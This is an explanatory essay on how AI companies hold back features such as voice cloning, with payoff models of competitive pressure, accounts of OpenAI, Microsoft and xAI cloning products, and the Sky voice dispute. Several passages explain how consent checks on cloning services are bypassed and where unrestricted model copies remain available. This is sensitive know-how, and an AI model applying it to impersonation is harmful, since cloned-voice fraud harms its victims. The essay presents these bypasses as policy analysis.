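# The record of AI companies holding back specific product features

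## What counts as holding back a feature, and why would competition undo it?

AI companies sometimes build a product feature that works and then decide not to sell it, or to sell it to only a few customers. They have done this with software that imitates a particular person's voice, chatbots that hold sexual conversations, and tools that identify strangers by their faces. The usual worries are fraud, loss of privacy and harm to people who never agreed to take part. A company can reverse its decision unless the law requires it to hold the feature back.

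The same problem arises with AI safety more generally. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on their long-term effectiveness as limited. Product features offer a record, now several years long, of what happens to a voluntary limit when rivals are free to ignore it.

### The forms restraint takes

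Voluntary restraint on a feature means that a company could build the feature, lawfully sell it and find buyers, but does not offer it, or offers it on narrower terms than it could. In the simplest case, the company never releases it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) records that Google announced its image generator Imagen and its sister company DeepMind announced the language model Gopher, but neither company gave outsiders access to its model.

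Gated access is a softer form, in which the company sells or lends the feature only to customers it approves. *Structured access* (2022) divides the controls into limits on who may use a system and for what, and limits on altering or copying it. Laboratories that print DNA to order work similarly, giving the customer the product but keeping the machine. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer who misbehaves. But approved users can share passwords or screens, Solaiman notes, and model files can leak. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but the model's weights (its trained parameters) leaked 12 days later.

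A moratorium is a declared pause on selling or using a feature, with or without an end date. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it released the language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while it and outside partners studied the possible harms.

Companies also keep selling a feature under an announced restriction that exempts some customers, products or uses. This exemption, or carve-out, can be larger than the restriction. Finally, a company may remove a feature after launch. Removal is the easiest form of holding back to recognise, because people have already seen the feature work.

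One release can combine several of these. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Anthropic limited distribution of its Claude Mythos 5 model in 2026 and offered the public Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards.

### Telling restraint from its look-alikes

A company is not showing restraint if it leaves out a feature because the law forbids selling it, because it does not work well enough, or because too few people would pay for it. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a collection of case studies by the research group AI Impacts, applies a stricter test. It counts only cases where someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not fall directly on them. That test excludes a company that stays out of a market purely because it expects lawsuits. The broader sense of voluntary restraint includes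 that company, since the law left the choice to it. The broader sense is also more practical, because motives are hard to observe.

Outsiders often cannot tell which explanation is right, because companies publish little about whether a prototype worked, what their lawyers advised or what sales they forecast. A company will probably cite ethics either way, since few companies gain by advertising weak sales. Both explanations may be true of IBM, for instance, which left the face recognition business in June 2020. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, reported the company's letter of principle to Congress, while The Express Tribune relayed a CNBC report that the business brought in no significant revenue.

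Developers withhold code and training details to protect their competitive position and intellectual property as well as to prevent misuse, and outsiders cannot tell from the refusal alone which reason mattered most. Holding back can also work as advertising. *Behold Mythos!* reports that some observers saw Anthropic's emphasis on the safety of its Mythos models as an effort to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology.

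Companies also hold back some features without the public knowing. At one end of Solaiman's scale, only a select group within the developer knows that the system exists. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, relied on more than two dozen sources to describe what the two companies were holding back, but most withheld features get no such reporting.

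Some public facts narrow the possible reasons a company hasn't released a feature. If the company has demonstrated the feature convincingly, technical failure is unlikely. If a rival sells the feature, buyers exist, and if the rival sells it openly in the same country, that suggests no ban applies. These facts don't reveal why the company held back, but together they are decent evidence that it gave something up.

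### Two outcomes to keep apart

In every case, people can easily confuse whether the company held back a feature with whether the feature stayed off the market. Firm-level restraint exists when one company does not offer a feature it is able to offer. Market-level restraint exists when the feature is not readily available from any supplier. A company can fully keep its promise for years while its would-be customers buy the same feature elsewhere. A feature can also stay off the market without any company promising to withhold it, if every company privately concludes that offering it would lose money.

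The word "readily" matters because a feature that only a skilled programmer can assemble reaches far fewer people than one built into a phone app. Open weights are trained parameters that a developer publishes for anyone to run. They make market-level restraint especially hard to restore because the developer cannot recall them and users can disable the safety controls.

A company that holds back a feature may still do some good when others sell it, by slowing the feature's spread or protecting the company's own users. But this does little for a victim whose attacker got the feature from another supplier.

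### An illustrative example with two firms

The reason to expect a gap between the two outcomes is that much of the harm falls on third parties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of intimate images made with AI without the subject's consent, which harm the person depicted. Companies have weaker incentives to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and a company that postpones a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Companies do bear some of the harm through lawsuits, fines and lost reputation, and the size of the gap depends a good deal on how much they bear.

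An example with invented numbers shows why. Two firms can each release or withhold the same feature, such as a voice-cloning tool. A firm that releases alone earns 10, and if both release, each earns 5. A firm that withholds while its rival releases loses 2 because some of its customers leave. If both withhold, each gets 0. Every firm that releases also bears an expected legal and reputational cost, L, so a firm that releases alone ends up with 10 − L, and if both release, each ends up with 5 − L.

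| L | If the rival releases: release / withhold | If the rival withholds: release / withhold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 / −2 | 7 / 0 | Both release; each gains 2 |
| 6 | −1 / −2 | 4 / 0 | Both release; each loses 1 |
| 8 | −3 / −2 | 2 / 0 | One releases and gains 2; one withholds and loses 2 |
| 12 | −7 / −2 | −2 / 0 | Neither releases |

At L = 3, releasing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and both firms profit. Restraint would simply mean giving up money.

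At L = 6, each firm still does better by releasing the feature, whatever its rival does. But if both release it, each loses 1, whereas each would have had 0 if both had stayed out. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both firms would sell the feature even if both sincerely wished that nobody did.

At L = 8, there is room for only one seller. If both firms release, each loses 3. If only one releases, it earns 2 and the other loses 2. So one firm releases and the other withholds. The firm that withholds may look principled even if it withheld only because its rival released first. If neither knows who will move first, the game also has an equilibrium in which each releases with probability two-thirds, and the feature then stays off the market one time in nine. At L = 12, neither firm wants to release, even alone, so the market stays empty without any agreement.

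Real rivals rarely face the same L. If a large firm has L = 12 and a start-up has L = 3, the start-up will release the feature and the large firm will withhold it, regardless of what the other does. The feature therefore reaches the market despite the large firm's restraint. The large firm loses 2, while the start-up makes 7 as the only seller instead of 2 in a shared market, so the large firm's restraint is worth 5 to its competitor. The large firm would gain from a law that raised the start-up's L above 10, because the start-up would then withhold the feature too and the large firm would no longer lose 2.

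Competition can change L. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, summarises research on ordinary products. According to that research, a firm's reputation can often make up for what buyers do not know about safety, but this works less well as the number of firms grows or their products become more alike. A crowded market may therefore reduce L, the cost that kept firms from offering the feature.

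Competition can also lead firms to spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. These firms pay for their own safety accidents, so a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. In the model, this generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The supplier may spend too little because it does not capture the full benefit. However, the finding concerns how much firms spend on the safety of a product they have already decided to sell, and Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks.

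### When rivals can cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then affiliated with OpenAI, consider whether firms can escape the kind of problem that two firms face at L = 6. They start with ordinary product safety, where buyers avoid dangerous goods, courts award damages and regulators set minimum standards. They think these pressures are probably why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race each other to the bottom on safety.

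They judge these pressures weaker for AI. Buyers cannot assess a complex model, much of the harm falls on outsiders, and little regulation aimed at AI existed when they wrote. A company also cannot expect to pay more in damages than it can afford, so it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes. This is one reason a start-up's L might be low. If being first is valuable, a company that cuts safety work to gain speed gives its rivals a reason to do the same. They can all end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier products. This is a collective action problem, because every company would be better off if all cooperated, yet each believes it does better by defecting.

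They use "cooperate" to mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development while still competing on everything else. Withholding a feature is an extreme version of this, and they count the revenue a company forgoes on lucrative but harmful systems among the costs of responsible development.

Their condition for cooperation is short. Let p be the probability that a company assigns to its rival cooperating. The company cooperates if

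p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

where a is its payoff when both cooperate, b when it cooperates alone, c when it defects against a cooperating rival, and d when both defect. Five factors help: high trust (a larger p), shared upside (a higher a), low exposure (a less painful b), low advantage (a lower c) and shared downside (a lower d).

With the payoffs of the two-firm example, the condition reduces to L > 7 + 3p. At L = 6, no amount of trust is enough, because even a firm certain that its rival will withhold would release and earn 4. The payoffs have to change. If attention from journalists and regulators reduces a lone seller's payoff by 5, selling alone loses 1. Trust then matters, because a firm does better to withhold whenever it puts the chance of its rival withholding above one half. Askell and colleagues describe a similar general solution, which is to change the incentives until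 mutual cooperation is rational and build enough confidence for companies to choose it.

At L = 8, a firm that trusts its rival to withhold is less likely to withhold itself. It withholds only if it thinks the rival's chance of withholding is below one third, because being the only seller is more attractive the surer it is that the rival will withhold. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this in their notes on anti-coordination games, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. The point deserves more than a note for product features, because a company that publicly swears off a feature may be telling a competitor that it can have the market to itself.

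"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" recommends four strategies: correcting mistaken beliefs about how far companies' interests conflict, joint research, more openness to oversight, and rewards or penalties tied to safety standards. Self-regulation has a mixed history in other industries. The paper contrasts the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, with Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme with a weaker reputation. One likely reason is that a government regulator backs the nuclear scheme and can impose sanctions.

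The analysis is deliberately simplified: it treats cooperation as all or nothing and assumes that each company can see whether the others keep their word. It also models only one round of play, which probably makes the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can punish a broken promise. Economists have since built fuller models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes as familiar the mechanism by which competition leads firms to underinvest in safety, and cites work in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

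### Whether it is a race at all

Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they concede that it may not. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and wait for clearer rules. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues more broadly that the fact that companies are racing does not show that racing serves their interests. Grace compares them to cities that haul wooden horses through their gates because enemy cities are doing so, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. If moving faster does not benefit a company, the expectation that a rival will release a feature anyway is a poor reason to release it.

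*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay about superintelligent AI, supports the objection with a calculation. Suppose that building such a system might cause a disaster that ruins the builder too, and that the disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good. Once the probability of disaster passes 10%, each side prefers to hold off as long as the other does. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and each side mainly needs assurance that the other will hold off.

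Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a related result with a formal model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose how fast to develop, while safety advances at a fixed rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is moderate, racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria, and if it is high, only keeping pace is. Keeping pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

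This probably does not stop competition from undoing restraint on ordinary product features. A fraud committed with a cloned voice hurts the victim, and perhaps the seller, but it does not put the seller's rivals out of business. The shared risk is low, and Fudenberg and Koh find only racing when it is low. Similarly, no value of L turns the two-firm example into a stag hunt unless the firm left out loses more than 5, and it loses only 2. A scandal that brought heavy regulation on the whole industry would be a kind of shared risk, and might change the calculation for some features.

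The objection still applies in a more modest form. Whether a feature makes money, and whether being first with it makes more, must be checked case by case. When a company says it had to release a feature because its rivals would, it is making a claim about payoffs that the sales figures may contradict.

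## Did withholding voice cloning keep it off the market?

Voice cloning generates new speech in a person's voice from a short recording. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta each built a system that could do this and decided not to release it. Smaller companies sold the same feature to people who gave little more than a name and an email address, so the large companies' restraint did not keep voice cloning off the market. That restraint may have slowed its spread somewhat, and it seems to have shaped the terms on which OpenAI later sold voice cloning.

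### How a short recording becomes a voice

OpenAI trained Voice Engine, the model at the centre of this case, on recordings paired with their transcripts, according to the company's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). The model learned to predict the sounds a speaker would most probably make when reading a given text, allowing for differences in voice, accent and speaking style.

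To clone a voice, a user supplies 15 seconds of the person's speech, a transcript of it, and the new text to be read aloud. The model then uses a process called diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it step by step until the result closely matches how that person would read the text. OpenAI does not retrain or adjust the model for each speaker.

Copying another person's voice is little harder than generating any other speech, because nobody has to train a new model for each speaker. The same model can produce both preset and cloned voices. OpenAI made the six preset voices in its first text-to-speech service for developers from 15-second samples of professional actors. The technology already worked, so letting customers upload other samples was mostly a product decision.

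### OpenAI's route from ten developers to "eligible customers"

OpenAI first developed Voice Engine in late 2022. It used the model for ChatGPT's voice mode in September 2023 and for its text-to-speech service for developers that November, both with preset voices only. Late in 2023 it also began testing custom voices privately with a few partners.

OpenAI had planned a larger launch of the feature, under the name Custom Voices, for 7 March 2024, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by BGR. Access would have gone first to 100 developers whose apps offered a social benefit or used the technology in innovative and responsible ways, and OpenAI had already set prices. It postponed the launch and announced a small preview on 29 March instead. About 10 developers had access by then, according to The Japan Times (2024). A spokesperson said OpenAI had scaled back the release after hearing from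 policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers.

OpenAI's decision to hold back Voice Engine looks like real restraint. The company had a working model and a price list, and Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone's voice* (2024), an Associated Press story, noted that several start-ups already sold voice cloning, so poor technology, lack of demand and a legal ban are unlikely explanations. The same story reported that OpenAI had applied to trademark the name Voice Engine ten days before the preview, which suggests it meant to sell the product eventually.

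In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI promised only that it would not release the technology widely "at this time" and would decide later whether and how to do so. It also named two safeguards that it thought any broad deployment should have: a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to detect and block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

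The partners in the preview accepted stricter terms. They needed explicit consent from the speaker, had to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio with an embedded signal that made its source traceable, and it monitored how partners used the model.

OpenAI held this position for well over a year. When it built speech generation into its GPT-4o model in 2024, it again restricted the general release to preset voices. New audio models in March 2025 had the same restriction, but OpenAI said in *Introducing next-generation audio models in the API* (2025) that it was exploring ways for developers to bring their own voices. The Decoder observed that by then GPT-4o's audio abilities had apparently replaced Voice Engine.

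OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers listed custom voices for "eligible customers" on 15 December 2025, about 20 months after the preview. In *Updates for developers building with voice*, Salama (2025) described this as broader access and said organisations could use the feature to speak to customers in a distinctive brand voice. He said eligibility was limited to keep use safe. Customers still had to go through the sales team when OpenAI released a new conversational voice model in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

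OpenAI now asks approved customers for two recordings. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed sentence stating that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI using it to create a synthetic voice model. OpenAI lists the sentence in 16 languages and rejects recordings that depart from it. The second is the sample to copy, which can last up to 60 seconds. OpenAI refuses the request if the two voices do not match. An organisation can create at most 20 voices.

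The consent sentence is public and the same for every speaker of a language, so someone who had already cloned a voice with another product could presumably make the clone read it. Approval by the sales team is therefore probably the stronger barrier, because it makes anonymous use difficult and gives OpenAI an identifiable customer whose access it can end.

Since 16 October 2026, OpenAI has also let every customer of its developer service create a voice from a written description, such as a calm adult voice with a mid-range pitch and an American accent. Customers don't have to provide a voice sample or a consent recording, and an organisation can save up to 100 of these voices. OpenAI forbids children's voices and requests to imitate a named person, public figure or fictional character.

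A written description is poorly suited to the family-emergency scam, where the caller has to sound like a particular grandchild. A patient user could still adjust the wording until the voice reminded listeners of someone famous. ChatGPT's Sky voice drew complaints about such a resemblance in 2024. OpenAI's rule against imitation covers named people, but it is unclear how the company would detect imitation of someone the user never names.

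OpenAI kept its literal promise, which was only to be cautious for the time being, but it relaxed its restraint in practice when it began selling custom voices beyond a small group of partners. In 2024 it withheld voice cloning from nearly everyone. Since December 2025 it has withheld only cloning without approval and recorded consent, so the present arrangement is more accurately called "gated access."

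The consent check meets one of the conditions OpenAI set in 2024. OpenAI's instructions for custom voices don't mention an automatic no-go list, though it might run one without disclosing it. OpenAI could also reasonably argue that sales to approved customers are not the broad deployment it had in mind.

### Microsoft withholds one model and cannot recall another

Microsoft went further than OpenAI with VALL-E 2, which it presented in 2024. It called the model purely a research project and said it had no plans to turn it into a product or widen public access. Microsoft reported on its *VALL-E Family* page that the model had reached human parity on two standard collections of recorded speech, meaning that the generated speech scored better than real recordings on word errors, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. The company added that any real-world version should include a way for speakers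 to approve the use of their voice and a model for detecting synthetic speech.

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released a different speech model, *VibeVoice* (2025), with few such controls. It can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation among as many as four speakers. It compresses speech into 7.5 frames per second, which a language model processes in order while a diffusion component fills in the acoustic detail. Microsoft published the weights as well as the code, so anyone could run the model at home.

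Eleven days later Microsoft removed the speech-generation code from its public repository. It said people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated intent, but did not describe those uses. Other people already had copies. A community version on GitHub (2025) includes a backup that its maintainers date to 4 September. *vibevoice-models*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, traces its copy of the larger VibeVoice model to an upload on the same day. Microsoft had published the material under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to copy and redistribute it.

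Microsoft's project page continued to link to the weights of the smaller model. Running the weights requires software, which outsiders have also supplied. *GGUF + pure-C++ runtime in CrispASR*, a post by a developer called cstr on Microsoft's own page for the model, offered a replacement program that includes voice cloning. The larger model also remains available through Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf* page, which gives sample code for copying a voice from a reference clip.

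That page also prohibits impersonating a real person without explicit, recorded consent, and it lists an audible disclaimer, an inaudible watermark and a log of requests as protections against misuse. The maintainers of the *vibevoice-models* collection describe these protections as built into the weights. But logging, at least, depends on the software that handles each request, and people who run VibeVoice on their own computers control that software.

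Removing the code probably still helped. A person now has to find a community copy, install it and own a suitable computer, which will put off many casual users. But the removal could not return things to how they stood on 24 August, and anyone determined enough to commit fraud can still install a copy.

Microsoft then became more careful. When it published a faster VibeVoice model in December 2025, it supplied the voices in a fixed, encoded form to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and asked anyone who wanted a different voice to contact the team, according to a copy of Microsoft's release notes. Microsoft had withheld VALL-E 2, but not voice cloning as such. Its Azure cloud service had offered approved customers a cloning feature called Personal Voice since May 2024. In June 2026 Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) announced a newer model that clones a voice from 5 to 60 seconds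 of audio, again for customers who apply for access. Microsoft says its controls admit only authorised, licensed voices and make unlicensed cloning impossible, which is a strong claim given that outsiders have beaten simpler consent systems.

Meta announced a speech model called Voicebox in June 2023 but withheld both the model and its code, citing the risk of misuse. In 2025, Google limited its Instant Custom Voice feature to approved customers and required a recorded statement of consent.

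### What people could buy in the meantime

ElevenLabs, a start-up that sells synthetic speech, was already well established when OpenAI announced its preview of Voice Engine. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that ElevenLabs had recently raised $80 million and that its users included more than 40% of the Fortune 500. The article also cited TechCrunch's finding that OpenAI had priced Voice Engine well below ElevenLabs' service. By holding Voice Engine back, OpenAI therefore spared ElevenLabs a cheaper competitor, much like the cautious firm in the two-firm example, which leaves more of the market to its rival.

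Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, assessed the safeguards on popular voice cloning products in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025). Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio, using tools from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify.

Four of the six companies, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, asked the researchers only to tick a box or make a similar declaration confirming that they had the legal right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew (2025). Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address to open an account, according to Claburn.

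Resemble AI tried to block old recordings by requiring live audio. NBC Miami reported that the researchers got round this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript asked the speaker to record a specific consent statement. NBC Miami called this somewhat effective, because an impostor would struggle to fake the statement without first cloning the voice on another service, but IT Brew described the check as easy to bypass.

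The two verdicts on Descript are compatible because other services were easy to use. An impostor could clone the target's voice with a product that only required ticking a box, have the clone read Descript's statement, and submit the recording. A careful company's consent check is therefore weaker when a careless company sells the same technology. OpenAI's fixed sentence has the same weakness, though OpenAI also screens its customers.

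Consumer Reports tested six products and found that unauthorised cloning was easy on ordinary commercial services almost a year after OpenAI's preview. It did not try to measure how often criminals misuse the products. Grace Gedye, who wrote the assessment, argued that some of the companies may already be violating consumer protection law. She acknowledged that open-source cloning software complicates any remedy, but thought it was still worthwhile to press American companies to do better.

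At least one of the six seems to have improved little since. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, published a complaint about Speechify that UCLA law students had prepared for state and federal authorities. According to the *Draft Complaint* (2026), Speechify now shows users a script to read aloud but does not check whether they read it. Users can also skip the script by uploading a file and ticking a box.

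The testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and made the clone repeat the message of a robocall that had used a fake Biden voice to tell New Hampshire voters to skip the January 2024 primary. They also generated a grandchild's plea for bail money. The cheapest plan that included cloning cost $19 a month. These allegations come from an advocacy group trying to persuade prosecutors, but they rest on simple tests that Speechify or a regulator could repeat.

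xAI, the large AI developer behind the Grok chatbot, has also entered the market, with looser terms than OpenAI's. It announced its voice cloning feature on X on 1 May 2026, promising a custom voice in under two minutes (xAI, 2026). According to xAI's *Custom Voices* page, the speaker reads a phrase aloud, and software transcribes it to check the words. The software then compares numerical summaries of that clip and the main recording to check that both contain the same voice. xAI says that users cannot clone someone else's voice or use an existing recording.

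According to xAI's current developer documentation, users can create up to 30 voices for free through its website. The feature is available only in the United States, excluding Illinois. xAI gives no reason for the exclusion, but a plausible one is the state's unusually strict biometric privacy law, which covers voiceprints and lets individuals sue. Enterprise customers can also create voices by uploading a file from their own software. The documentation for that method lists only a reference recording as required and has no field for a consent recording. xAI may check these customers in other ways, but the documented process fits poorly with its statement that every custom voice passes both checks.

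The main options in 2026 differ mostly in how hard they make it to copy a stranger:

| Supplier | Who can clone from a recording | How the supplier checks consent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Customers whom the sales team approves | Speaker reads a fixed sentence; OpenAI matches it to the sample |
| Microsoft AI | Customers who apply for access | System admits only authorised, licensed voices, according to Microsoft |
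| xAI | Website users in the US outside Illinois | Speaker reads a phrase; xAI matches it to the recording |
| Speechify, as the Consumer Federation of America describes it | Subscribers paying from $19 a month | Tick-box, plus a script that users can ignore or skip |
| VibeVoice copies | Anyone able to install the software | Terms require recorded consent, with nobody to enforce them |

Voice cloning has become cheap enough that some sellers treat it as basic infrastructure. LiveKit, which provides tools for building voice agents, sends an uploaded clip to several speech companies at once, so that if one fails during a phone call, another company's copy of the voice can take over. There are also open models besides VibeVoice. A commenter on Hacker News found VibeVoice noisy and slow and preferred two others, Chatterbox Turbo and Qwen TTS.

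### What is known about fraud and detection

Cloned-voice fraud is real, but nobody has a good count of it. The US Federal Trade Commission received more than 845,000 reports of impostor scams in 2024 and keeps no separate figure for cloned voices, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams*. The Consumer Federation of America's complaint against Speechify puts reported losses to impostor scams at $3.5 billion in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 level. It also cites FBI figures for government impersonation alone, which rose from $394 million in 2023 to almost $798 million in 2025.

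The scam totals are weak evidence about voice cloning because they include text messages, emails and calls in which the criminal used their own voice. A caller pretending to be a tax official, for example, does not need to sound like anyone in particular. Some of the rise since 2020 may also come from better reporting or from scams that don't involve AI. The figures are compatible with voice cloning having caused a large share of the increase or hardly any of it.

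Gary Schildhorn, a lawyer in Philadelphia, told a Senate panel in 2023 about a call from someone who sounded like his son, crying and saying that he had hurt a pregnant woman in a car accident and was in jail. An accomplice posing as the son's attorney then told Schildhorn to wire money, but his real son called before he could send it. Schildhorn's call and the fake Biden robocalls both came before OpenAI's preview, so criminals did not need Voice Engine. After the robocalls, the Federal Communications Commission outlawed AI-generated voices in scam robocalls, but the ruling did not stop companies from selling voice-cloning tools.

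Some evidence suggests that people may be unable to hear the difference between synthetic and real speech. Rahul Sood of Pindrop told Axios that the human ear can no longer distinguish the two. Pindrop sells fraud detection, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though this does not make it wrong. Microsoft tested whether listeners preferred MAI-Voice-2 or real recordings across 11 languages. Of 2,222 responses, 45.5% favoured the synthetic speech, 44% favoured the real recording and 10.5% were ties.

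The result shows that listeners liked the synthetic speech about as much as real speech. It does not measure how often they detected the clone, because a listener could recognise it and still prefer it for its clarity. Microsoft also says that in its similarity evaluations the generated speech was indistinguishable from recordings of the same voice. Detecting a clone is in most respects harder for a victim than for a test listener, because the victim hears a compressed phone line, is probably frightened, and has no reason to suspect a clone. Good clones therefore seem likely to fool many people, though there is no reliable figure for how many.

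### Whether the delay was worth it

OpenAI wanted society to prepare for voice cloning while it held the feature back. In 2024 it urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. It also called for policies to protect people's voices, public education about convincing fakes, and better ways to trace where audio comes from. It had begun showing the technology to senior policymakers in the summer of 2023.

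Withholding a voice-cloning tool gives banks extra time only if criminals cannot get one elsewhere, and in the spring of 2024 they could. Banks that still relied on voice checks faced clones from existing sellers whether or not OpenAI released its own tool. OpenAI's public warning may have done more good than the withholding, because a well-known company was telling banks that a security measure had stopped working. But in July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve conference he was alarmed that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint to authorise large transfers.

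The delay still seems more likely to have had a small benefit than none. Voice Engine would have been cheaper than ElevenLabs, and OpenAI could have offered it to a very large base of developers. A full release in 2024 would probably have put cloning into more apps and within reach of more people, including dishonest ones. Without separate figures for cloned-voice fraud, it is hard to say whether the delay prevented a noticeable number of crimes.

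The delay also presumably kept Voice Engine from people it could have helped, including some who cannot speak. In OpenAI's preview, doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute in Rhode Island used it to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, working from the soundtrack of a video she had recorded for a school project. Another partner, Livox, makes communication devices for people with disabilities and used the model to offer more natural voices in several languages.

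Withholding voice cloning harmed patients less than it first appears, because they and hospitals could turn to other sellers while OpenAI waited. The availability of other sellers also made the safety benefit small. OpenAI's partners included a hospital programme and a maker of speech devices, so its restriction did not shut patients out entirely.

The consent checks that replaced outright withholding may be a more lasting obstacle. Under OpenAI's published rules, the patient in Rhode Island would have had to read the consent sentence aloud word for word, in a voice that matched the school video. xAI advertises its cloning feature for people who have lost the ability to speak, but requires a spoken phrase and refuses existing recordings. People can therefore clone their voices before they lose their speech, but not afterward from old videos. A hospital could confirm the patient's identity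 and consent instead, but staff would have to review each such request individually.

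## Why do companies avoid copying celebrities' voices without permission?

Companies that sell AI voices take more care with celebrities than with ordinary people. The most likely reason is that famous performers can show that a voice is theirs, show what it is worth and afford a lawyer. This explains fairly well which voices companies choose for their own products, but it explains much less about what they let users make.

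### How ChatGPT lost a voice called Sky

In May 2023, casting directors working for OpenAI issued a call for actors to voice ChatGPT and received more than 400 submissions in under a week, according to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024). OpenAI chose five actors and recorded them in San Francisco in June and July. On 11 September, Sam Altman spoke to Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*, about becoming a sixth voice. She declined a week later, and on 25 September OpenAI launched its five voices, including one named Sky.

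The Sky voice had been in ChatGPT for almost eight months when the dispute began. On 10 May 2024, Altman asked Johansson's team whether she might reconsider. Three days later, OpenAI demonstrated its GPT-4o model with a female voice that many viewers found oddly flirtatious, and Altman posted the single word "her" on X. Johansson's lawyers wrote two letters asking how OpenAI had created Sky. OpenAI stopped using the voice on 19 May.

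Johansson said her closest friends could not tell the voice from her own, and that OpenAI agreed to remove it only "reluctantly". She took Altman's post as a hint that the likeness was intentional. Altman replied that OpenAI had cast a different actor before contacting Johansson and had never intended a resemblance (Grantham-Philips, 2024, *Scarlett Johansson says she’s ‘shocked, angered and in disbelief’*). He apologised for communicating badly, but not for the voice.

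The available evidence mostly supports OpenAI's account of the casting. The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* drew on documents, recordings and interviews with people involved. The casting flier asked for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45, with warm, engaging and charismatic voices. The actor's agent said OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or the film to her client. The newspaper listened to short recordings from the actor's first voice test and found her natural voice sounded identical to Sky.

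This contradicts the popular story that OpenAI hired a substitute after Johansson refused, which SFist (2024) was still repeating in September. It also makes it very unlikely that OpenAI built Sky from Johansson's recordings.

OpenAI's reason for liking this actor is less clear. OpenAI supplied the documents, and a team may not write down that it chose a voice because the voice reminded them of a film. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, told the Post that Altman was travelling for much of the casting and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, made the decisions alone. Jang thought Sky sounded nothing like Johansson, although both voices are breathy and husky. Altman's approaches to Johansson and his post suggest that he, at least, welcomed the association with the film. Johansson did not sue, so no court has examined the question.

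OpenAI called the withdrawal a pause, but Sky has not returned. Later in 2024 the company added five voices, for a total of nine without Sky, according to OODA Loop. OpenAI remastered those nine for its 2026 voice system. The help page *ChatGPT Voice* still lists them as the main choices, along with extra voices for particular languages.

### What the law says about sound-alikes

Celebrities in these disputes usually rely on the right of publicity, a person's legal claim over commercial use of their name, voice or appearance. In the United States this right comes mainly from state law. The best-known precedent on imitated voices is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

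In 1985, Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted the singer Bette Midler for a car commercial. Her manager refused, so the agency hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record. Many of Hedwig's friends thought they were hearing Midler.

The court found that Midler had a claim under California common law. It held that sellers commit a wrong when they deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product, but it declined to rule that every imitation in an advertisement is unlawful. Midler had no claim under copyright, because the agency had licensed the song and nobody can copyright a voice, or under California's publicity statute, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's.

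Midler eventually won $400,000, according to *J385*, a University of Oregon course page on communication law. The singer Tom Waits won a total of $2.6 million after suing the snack maker Frito-Lay over a similar imitation, according to the same page.

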